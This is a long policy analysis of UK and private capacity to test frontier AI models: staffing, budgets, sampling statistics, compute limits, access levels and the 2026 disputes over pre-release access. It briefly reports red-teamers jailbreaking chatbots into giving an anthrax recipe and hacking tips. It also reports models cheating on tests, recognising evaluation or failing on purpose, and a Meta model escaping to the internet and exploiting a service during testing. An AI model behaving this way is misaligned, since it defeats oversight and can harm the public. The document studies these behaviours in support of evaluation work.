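AISI has more skilled staff, money and computing power than most private assurers because British ministers chose to pay for them. A rich company or donor could do the same, since this requires no special state power. The US government has chosen to spend much less on its own testing body. Both government and private testers are short of time, because the developer decides how long outsiders can test a model before release.

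### The people a test needs

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. AISI's red team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

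Engineers who understand language models can get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, but most of them could not tell whether a recipe for a biological weapon would work. A confident answer does not help an attacker if it contains a mistake that makes the recipe fail, so a microbiologist has to check it. The team also needs a statistician to decide how many attempts to make and whether chance could explain a difference between two models. Very few people can do all of this work, so a tester has to hire several specialists and get them to work together.

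Testing is also getting harder. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models cheat more on tests than they used to and are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Testers therefore need to read what a model did as well as record its score, which takes skilled people a long time.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks*. They come from technology companies, universities and non-profit laboratories, and some of their policy and operations colleagues come from the national security services. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees probably counts only the technical staff.

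Private testers have many of the same skills. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how much computing power models need for longer tasks, it used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks from METR. In an earlier experiment, AISI and the commercial firm Irregular each gave models more room to work on private cyber tasks, and both found that success rates rose substantially. Irregular evidently had the engineers and tasks for such work.

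### Pay and hiring

According to The Star, AISI pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A researcher who turned down $2 million a year would earn about 90% less at AISI. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay long.

AISI's management earns little more. In June 2026 AISI advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and had to sell his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

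AISI pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and contributes 28.97% of the base salary to their pensions. For someone with a hypothetical base salary of £70,000 and an allowance of £75,000, the pension contribution is about £20,000 a year. Few private employers contribute as much, but this does little to close a pay gap of a million pounds or more.

A private assurer can set its own salaries and offer shares, so it should find it easier than AISI to compete on pay, but most of the assurance industry earns too little to do so. AISI's main attraction is influence, which a firm could not easily offer. AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that research there turns into policy unusually directly and that staff have a lot of access to senior decision-makers.

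Irving also thought that AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A non-profit could have the second advantage too, and Irving left AISI to start one.

Civil service rules normally make government hiring slow. The best AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates appointments and normally requires fair and open competition for each job, but a 2010 law lets it make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them.

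When AISI asked for help in 2024, the commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for certain types of role without seeking permission each time. AISI had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The commission was satisfied with the results, so it expanded the pilot to let the department make more such appointments and offered the method to other public bodies. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

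These exceptions remove a disadvantage that private firms never had. The commission did not report how quickly AISI now hires. Hiring within a week still looks ambitious, because technical applicants face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, and some also need vetting.

### Signs of strain in 2026

Several AISI employees have taken mental-health leave or sought professional counselling, the Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026. According to a summary of the story in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, four people familiar with the matter cited the intense testing before each new model's release and how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. The story also described growing psychological strain among researchers who build AI, so the problem is not limited to government. But a team already working at capacity before each release will find it hard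 to test more models or test them more thoroughly.

AISI has lost much of its senior leadership too. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced its first director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By the end of November 2026 AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving has left, and AISI's careers page also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from her full-time role at the end of September but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

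The departures of Irving and Leung show how much AISI relies on a few people whom the government cannot easily replace at the salaries it offers. A private firm of 20 people would be even more vulnerable if it lost its best researcher. The departures are not evidence that the work drove people out, since Irving gave family reasons for leaving and the Cabinet Office cited Leung's personal circumstances.

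### Budgets

AISI has £66 million a year, or about $89 million by The Star's conversion. This pays for dangerous-capability tests and much else, including research on how AI influences people's views and on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. AISI can also draw on more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

AISI's budget is roughly six to nine times the size of CAISI's. The Star put CAISI's budget at about $10 million for 2026, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gave an operating budget of $15 million. The two figures may cover different years or costs. IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, which is close to what AISI already gets. CAISI can borrow experts from the weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, so the US government can put more into a test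 than CAISI's budget suggests.

METR has relied mainly on donations. In 2024 it announced a gift of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. That is roughly a fifth of AISI's annual budget, but more than CAISI receives in a year on either estimate. One grant is a poor guide to an organisation's finances, but it shows that donors can pay for testing on the scale of a small government institute.

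DSIT valued Britain's commercial assurance industry at £1.01 billion in 2024, or about £1.9 million for each of its roughly 524 companies. AISI's £66 million budget is 34 times that average, but the ratio exaggerates the gap. DSIT's figure is gross value added, which is roughly what a company earns from customers minus what it pays other companies for goods and services, whereas AISI's budget has to cover those purchases too. The average also combines large consultancies with tiny start-ups, and many of the 524 companies check their own systems.

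The gap looks smaller when measured by staff. DSIT's estimate of 12,500 employees averages about 24 per company, and AISI has about four times that number in technical staff alone.

The industry's value added is also only about £81,000 per employee, which has to cover both wages and profits. A typical firm could not pay many people AISI's top rate of £145,000, let alone match a frontier developer's pay. An assurer that wanted to test frontier models would need customers who pay much more than those who buy bias audits of hiring tools.

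### How many attempts are enough?

Language models behave somewhat randomly, so a model that fails a task once may succeed the next time. Testers therefore run the same task repeatedly to estimate the model's success rate. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but a model with a lower or higher true rate could easily have produced the same result. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to find the range of plausible rates. If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* independent attempts, the ends of the interval are:

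(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the part before the division sign is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the part after it is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from about 22% to 40%. Ten times as many attempts make the interval a little over a third as wide.

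This matters most when an attacker gets only one chance, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the defenders. With one attempt, a criminal would probably fail using a model with an 11% success rate but would probably succeed using one with a 60% rate. If the criminal can safely try ten times, even the weaker model has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

A tester who has time for only 10 attempts cannot show that a model is unable to do something dangerous, because a model that fails all 10 could still have a true success rate as high as about 28%. If the model fails all 100 of 100 attempts, the upper limit is just under 4%.

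Testers also learn little about other tasks by repeating the same one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. If the testers treat these as 200 separate results, the interval for its success rate is about 43% to 57%. But they have tested only 20 tasks, so the interval for its success rate on similar tasks in general is about 30% to 70%. To narrow it, they need more tasks, which take specialists' time to write and computing power to run.

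### Computing power per attempt

Testers also have to decide how much computing power, usually counted in tokens, to allow for each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that low limits can hide dangerous abilities. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. No model finished the simulated company network with a limit below 30 million.

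AISI also measured the effect as a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A tester using the lower limit would have seriously underestimated those models. But extra tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, probably because it had no good way to check its answers.

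With a fixed budget, a tester can make more attempts only by making each one shorter. A billion tokens would cover 10 attempts of 100 million tokens each, or 400 attempts of 2.5 million. On AISI's simulated network, the 10 long attempts give a wide interval for the success rate. The 400 short attempts would probably all fail, giving a precise but badly misleading estimate of almost zero.

At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $500, and 100 attempts at the same task cost $50,000. A large developer or a government could easily afford that. But running 10 such tasks on three versions of a model would cost $1.5 million, more than half of the average British assurance company's annual value added (about $2.6 million).

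AISI has priority access to a UK public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which includes a planned exascale supercomputer. Other researchers also use the programme. AISI can use these machines to run open-weight models and develop its methods, but they are much less useful for testing closed models, which normally run on their developers' computers. A private assurer can rent similar hardware from a cloud company, though it may pay more or wait longer.

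### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 some outside testers complained to Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer caps the number of tokens that can pass through this connection, and the testers reached the cap too quickly to run large tests. Bigger tests were also becoming too expensive for some of them.

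A shared limit on the connection can undo the advantage of a large budget, because testers can't raise it by buying more computers. Suppose the connection carries a million tokens a minute. One tester using it alone could make 10 attempts of 100 million tokens each in about 17 hours, and 100 attempts in about a week. If five testers shared it equally, each would need three and a half days for 10 attempts and five weeks for 100. With only four days before release, each could make about 11 attempts, and the resulting interval would probably be nearly as wide as 11% to 60%.

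A government has no automatic advantage here either. AISI may get more time or a higher limit because developers value its advice, but it still depends on their goodwill, as private testers do. Chan described the short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks as "downstream" of the testers' dependence on voluntary access. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, would rather test models during training than just before release, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before then. That would give testers more time, but they would have to repeat some of the work as the model changed.

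AISI has built optstop, free software that makes better use of scarce time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes how it tracks the uncertainty in each estimate and stops running a task once the estimate is precise or has stabilised. In trials on public benchmarks, it needed 57% to 97% fewer runs than planned, without affecting the scores. It requires more evidence when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

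Those savings came from tests with many repeated runs. A tester who can run only 10 long attempts has few to cut, and optstop cannot narrow an interval without enough data. It would help more with large sets of short tasks, and the tester could then use the tokens saved there on the long ones.

### How a firm could close the gap

A private assurer could hire people who learned the work inside government. Peter Wallich, for example, went from advising on AI risk at AISI to the Constellation Institute, a US non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Former officials can judge which tests are worth running, but they cannot take secret files with them. Senior ones may also need permission to take an outside job and may have to wait before starting it. A Civil Service Commission review published in November 2026 recommended modernising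 these rules.

A small firm could keep a core of engineers and statisticians and bring in virologists or network-security experts for particular tests, instead of employing a full-time specialist in every field. Amazon and Nemesys Insights also brought in outside experts, recruiting 67 for their study of weapons planning. The firm would have to agree terms with its specialists in advance, because it could not find and brief a virologist in the few days before a release.

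A new firm could also start with free software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing framework, could significantly lower costs for new firms and give them a pool of workers who already know the tools. In June 2026 the institute released more of its research software in an "Engineering Playbook". With free tools, a firm doesn't have to build its own testing system, but it still has to write good private tasks.

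Long contracts would probably help private assurers most. A firm that earns money only when a developer releases a model still has to pay its staff between releases, and may lose them to the same developer. An annual retainer would let it keep a team together and prepare tests in advance. The contract could also guarantee a minimum testing period and a private connection with a high token limit, which would help the firm more than a larger fee would.

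As a rough illustration, a firm with 25 specialists who cost £200,000 each would spend £5 million a year on staff. Computing, outside experts and secure offices might add £3 million, for a total of £8 million. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, so the firm would have to concentrate on one or two fields. Five frontier developers could fund it for £1.6 million each a year, which is less than some of them pay a single researcher.

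Developers are therefore the obvious source of money, but a firm that relies on them has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Donors such as those behind METR can pay instead, although their priorities may change. The British government's £11 million assurance fund would cover this imaginary firm's costs for about 16 months if the firm received all of it. But DSIT intends the fund for innovative methods, so it is unlikely to pay for routine testing.

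The government could also become a customer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that operators of critical national infrastructure will sometimes need a British firm to evaluate the models they use, and that AISI could help set the requirements. This would give assurers income that does not come from developers. However, a power company buys a model after its release, when the tester has more time but can no longer warn anyone before the model is out. To test models earlier, a firm would still need the developer's permission and someone to pay its staff to be ready.

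## How testers get models before release

Outsiders can test an unreleased closed model only if its developer gives them access. AISI has security-cleared staff, advice from the intelligence agencies and £66 million a year, but no British law obliges a developer to give it anything. Private assurers have no right to a model either. Yet in 2026 one of them, METR, saw internal Anthropic information that the company later refused to show to a committee of MPs.

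### Why a developer agrees

A developer may provide a model out of goodwill, under a contract, because of political or commercial pressure, or because the law requires it. Many arrangements combine these, but which one the tester is relying on matters when the developer would rather refuse.

AISI relies mostly on developers' goodwill for access to models before release. This suits both sides, because the developer can give access quickly and gets free help finding the model's weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But a developer can refuse access to its next model without giving a reason.

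A contract can settle which version of a model the tester gets, how long the test lasts and what the tester may publish. Commercial testers such as Irregular work for developers under such contracts, which give them real access but also carry risks. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake let a Meta model reach the internet during one of Irregular's tests, and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. If a developer breaks the contract, the tester can sue for money, but a court would probably not order the developer to hand over a secret model in time for its launch. A tester that sues its client is also unlikely to be hired again.

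The US government can put pressure on developers that refuse to share models before release, because it buys AI services, controls exports and can bar a company from its supply chains. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that giving the US government early access can help a developer win public contracts. It also argues that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was, has little power to refuse. Britain has less leverage because it is a much smaller customer and controls much less of what American developers need.

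Only a law gives the tester a right to access the model. It applies to every developer within its scope, including those that have never volunteered for testing. However, a law takes years to pass, applies only to companies within the state's jurisdiction, and secures only the kind of access its drafters thought to include.

### How deep the access goes

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the model. The main levels are these:

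| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Put prompts to the version customers will use | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Reduced safeguards | Test the model with filters off and less training to refuse | Whether the model is holding back on purpose |
| Reasoning and fine-tuning | Read the model's working, and train it further on the developer's servers | What the developer has learned from its own tests |
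| Internal documents and staff | Check the developer's claims about training, safeguards and use inside the company | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Model weights | Run, alter and study the model on the tester's own computers | How the developer trained it and will monitor its use |

Ordinary queries can tell a tester very little about what a model is able to do. If a tester asks a model 200 questions about weapons, it might refuse 180 and answer 15 of the other 20 correctly. Without the refusals, it might have answered anywhere from 15 to 195 correctly. A version with reduced safeguards would remove most of this uncertainty, which is why AISI asks for one.

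Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a tester who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether a model could not do a task or failed it deliberately. Access to the model's written reasoning sometimes shows which, although the reasoning may leave out some of what affected the answer.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A tester who has them can work without the developer watching and without a shared connection slowing the test. The weights are also a developer's most valuable asset, and a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. A government can offer to keep them on a classified network, which few private assurers could match. When US nuclear officials tested Claude, Anthropic put the model in a top secret cloud environment, but that does not mean the officials could copy or change the weights.

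The access a tester needs depends on the question, so deeper access is not always more useful. To find out whether a model can write an exploit, a tester needs the model, and the company's emails would add little. The weights would be nearly useless for finding out how far the developer already relies on the model for its own research, which requires internal records.

Developers reasonably worry that a tester given access to a model could leak secrets or be hacked. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a RUSI paper on closed models, sets out an "Access–Risk Matrix" and ways to reduce the risks. There is still no agreed minimum level of access. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access a developer has given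 them. Two testers can therefore both report that they tested a model before release, even if one had the unrestricted version and the other had only a chat window.

### The British and American agreements

AISI's arrangements with developers are voluntary. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and both state that they are not legally binding. Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026. In July, according to eWEEK, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI was getting access to recent "core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. His list did not include xAI or Meta, and limiting access to "core" models could let a developer withhold others.

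The government does not publish a list of the models AISI has tested. In a parliamentary question in January 2026, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders therefore usually learn that AISI tested a model only when AISI or the developer discloses it, and may never learn that a developer refused access.

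CAISI, the American institute, has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations. That total is a poor measure of its influence over developers because it includes models that anyone can use, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models, which CAISI could test without permission.

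The British and American institutes have much the same formal rights, but the American one, CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls. In June 2026 the department applied those controls to a frontier model.

### How Britain lost and regained access in 2026

According to RUSI, a US export-control order of 12 June required Anthropic to "suspend all access" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not easily separate them from Americans, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide. It had launched Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class as Mythos, three days before the order.

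Four days later, peers asked the British government about the episode. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. This did not address the worry behind the question. Read literally, the American order also covered AISI's British staff. It is unclear whether AISI lost its access in June. If it did, the interruption lasted six weeks at most, because by 25 July AISI was running Mythos 5 in the cyber tests that went wrong.

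Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. The newspaper also reported that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic did not explain its decision. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access.

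Around the same time, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. British officials pointed to this as proof that the system still worked. It showed that at least some American developers were still cooperating, and for a few weeks it seemed possible that the refusal was Anthropic's own choice about one restricted model.

That explanation became less likely on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If that is the policy, either US agencies had finished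 testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI got it, or officials had not applied the policy consistently.

Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated these as the models in question, but neither company confirmed holding them back.

Access returned in October. On the 12th, Narayan announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the US to secure this, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for it himself. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But he added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

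Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's story to the Telegraph's. It lasted about 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. In that time, AISI missed the chance to test at least one important model, and perhaps as many as four, before release.

On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They thought AI systems that can improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". This strengthens the case that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made for testing models during training, not just before release.

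On 30 November, Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before. Developers can choose whether to accept AISI's help.

### Did the voluntary system fail?

Critics think events in the autumn showed that voluntary access has no force. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". According to TNW, which collected these reactions, McBride expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset. It might then see foreign institutes with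 early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

A more hopeful reading is that the system recovered. Britain regained access within weeks without passing a law or, as far as anyone knows, paying for it. OpenAI had cooperated with AISI in the same month as the dispute. Developers also have a reason to want AISI involved, since it has much more money than CAISI, its American counterpart, and found serious weaknesses in earlier models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" partly because AISI has more capacity than CAISI.

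Both readings fit the facts, but the critics' reading explains them better. Access stopped after Washington objected and resumed after it relented. Nothing in the public record suggests that Britain could have insisted on access. Regaining access also doesn't protect AISI from the next dispute, which need not be about AI. An American lawyer, for example, suggested on X that Britain might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship".

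Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which shut out AISI and would presumably have shut out a private British assurer too. An American non-profit might have kept its access. In this dispute, the tester's nationality seems to have mattered more than whether it was public or private. The British state's advantage was that it could bargain with the US government once AISI had lost access, whereas a private firm would have had no minister to lobby the White House.

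TNW suggested judging the arrangement by whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. That is a fair test, but it is hard to apply because the government refuses to say which models it tests. As of early December, the public evidence is mostly a minister's assurance, along with Anthropic's written statement to MPs on 4 December that it looked forward to continuing its work with AISI.

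### The EU's power to demand a model

The European Union has the legal power that Britain lacks. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to check that the developer is obeying the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. A warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

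To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission does not seem to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 since then. The best-known European access to a frontier model in this period was negotiated. TNW reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks with Anthropic, and still did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA is not the AI Office and cannot use Article 92, so its experience is weak evidence of how the power would work, but it does show that a European body could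 wait months for a model that AISI already had.

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including from outside government, to evaluate a model on its behalf. A private assurer appointed this way could get a model through a demand that the developer cannot lawfully refuse. However, the experts must be independent of AI developers. A firm that earns most of its income from the companies it tests would struggle to meet that condition, while a non-profit funded by donations might meet it more easily.

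The Act has two weaknesses for pre-release testing. It mainly covers models that a developer has put on the European market, so the Commission would probably struggle to demand one still in development. A foreign government can also issue a conflicting order. If the Commission had asked for Fable 5 in mid-June, Anthropic could have complied only by breaking American export law.

RUSI contrasts the EU's powers, which have a published basis in law, with the executive order of June 2026, under which the US government seeks early access to models based on a secret threshold. Publishing the rule has an advantage, because a developer that thinks the Commission has asked for too much can read it and challenge the request in court.

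### British proposals for a legal duty

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election, but by December 2026 the government had not passed such a law. The newsletter writer oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the promise made sense in 2024 but rested on abilities that were then hypothetical, and that models such as Mythos now have them.

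Ministers have not committed to legislation. In his July evidence to Parliament, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule legislation out. On 23 September, the day before the White House request became public, he wrote to MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, discusses testing by regulators before AI systems reach the market in its chapter on the problems with existing protections. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims.

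This committee praised AISI's work but argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action if AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. A law that guaranteed only access would let AISI discover a danger, but the developer could still release the model.

Twelve days later, Prime Minister Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, but no statutory duty to submit models for testing. He said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles would be that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, to be shared between frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government's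 Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, and does not address testers' access to models.

A British testing law would be difficult to write. eWEEK notes that it would have to define whether the testing requirement covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it can use a command line. The law would also have to set when the requirement starts. If it starts at public release, a developer could use an untested model internally for months. An earlier start would involve officials in the development process.

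Jurisdiction is a harder problem because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but a developer might then launch there late, leaving British companies waiting for a tool that their competitors, and criminals abroad, already had. A British law would probably be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although its owner is American.

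A statutory duty would still help. It would cover developers that have never volunteered, and it would give a company a reason to refuse an informal request from Washington, like the one the White House made in September, because British law would require the company to provide the model. A British law would have been of little use against a formal export-control order like the one in June.

### What Anthropic showed METR

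While Britain was trying to regain access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit, internal data and documents of a kind AISI is not publicly known to have had. METR wanted to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models do much of the research may lose track of what those models are doing. METR could not learn this by questioning a model, so it needed to see how quickly successive models had improved and how staff were using them.

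METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agreed.

The public cannot check how METR reached this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for its reasons and the full report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed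 up other developers. She would not give it to the committee and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a good argument, because a reason not to publish something is not automatically a reason to keep it from Parliament, and Anthropic had already shown the material to one outsider under agreed conditions. But the committee has eleven members and staff, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Byrne's letter was only a request. A Commons committee can formally order people in Britain to produce documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal.

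An elected committee had therefore failed to get what a private body received by invitation. This is strong evidence that a body doesn't have to be a government to see inside a frontier developer. It is weaker evidence that private access can replace a legal right, because Anthropic chose the assessor, agreed to the subject, decided what the public could read, and could decline to repeat the exercise next year.

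METR did keep some independence. In a separate review, also published in November, it said that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Donations provide most of METR's funding, so it could risk annoying a developer more easily than a commercial assurer could. But the redactions also prevented METR from showing the public all of its reasons for disagreeing with Anthropic.

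OpenAI also opened its records to METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in. But outsiders already knew about that incident, so the company had an interest in a credible investigation. We can't infer from two invitations how a developer would treat a tester who wanted to examine something nobody outside the company had noticed.

### Would a developer rather have a private tester?

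A developer has good reasons to prefer a private tester to a regulator. A regulator that finds a problem can impose a fine or order changes, whereas a private tester can only report it, usually within limits the developer has agreed to. The developer can choose a tester whose methods it respects, protect its secrets with a confidentiality agreement, and end the relationship if it wants to. It may also worry that a public body will pass documents to other agencies or have to produce them in court. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

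Like a private tester, AISI has no power to fine a developer or block a release, so a developer risks less by showing it an embarrassing weakness. Giving AISI legal powers might therefore guarantee it access to models but make developers less willing to discuss them, including in informal talks between AISI and the developers' own evaluators. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

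Governments can tell developers what their intelligence agencies know about attackers, which private testers cannot. Their approval may also count for more with ministers and large customers, who know that developers often pay for private tests. In the US, cooperating with the government may also earn a developer political favour, or at least avoid a repeat of what happened in June.

A developer might want binding rules. If one company gives testers four weeks with each model and its rival gives them four days, the more careful company loses more than three weeks on every release. A law that required the same of both would remove that disadvantage. This may be partly why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November that would require outside testing of frontier models and put evaluators inside the companies. In the letter to MPs, White refuses them the unredacted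 report in one paragraph and mentions the proposal in the next.

Those preferences reflect who would be easiest to work with, and they are a poor guide to who would do the best test. Developers are most comfortable with testers they can stop inviting. A commercial assurer with five clients that publishes a damaging report on one of them could lose a fifth of its income and access to that company's next model. AISI would keep its funding after such a report but might lose its access. The AI Office, however, can make another demand under Article 92, and the developer has to answer it or risk the fine.

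## How the work can be divided between governments and private firms

A government that wants a frontier model tested can do all the work itself, leave it to private assurers, or share it with them. When they share it, officials might write the threat model and pay a firm to build the tasks. Researchers have produced two detailed plans for sharing the work. One keeps the most dangerous tests close to government, and the other hands most testing to private auditors whom governments supervise. Both plans depend on testers who have no strong interest in the result, and governments can have such an interest as well as firms.

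### Lessons from nine other industries

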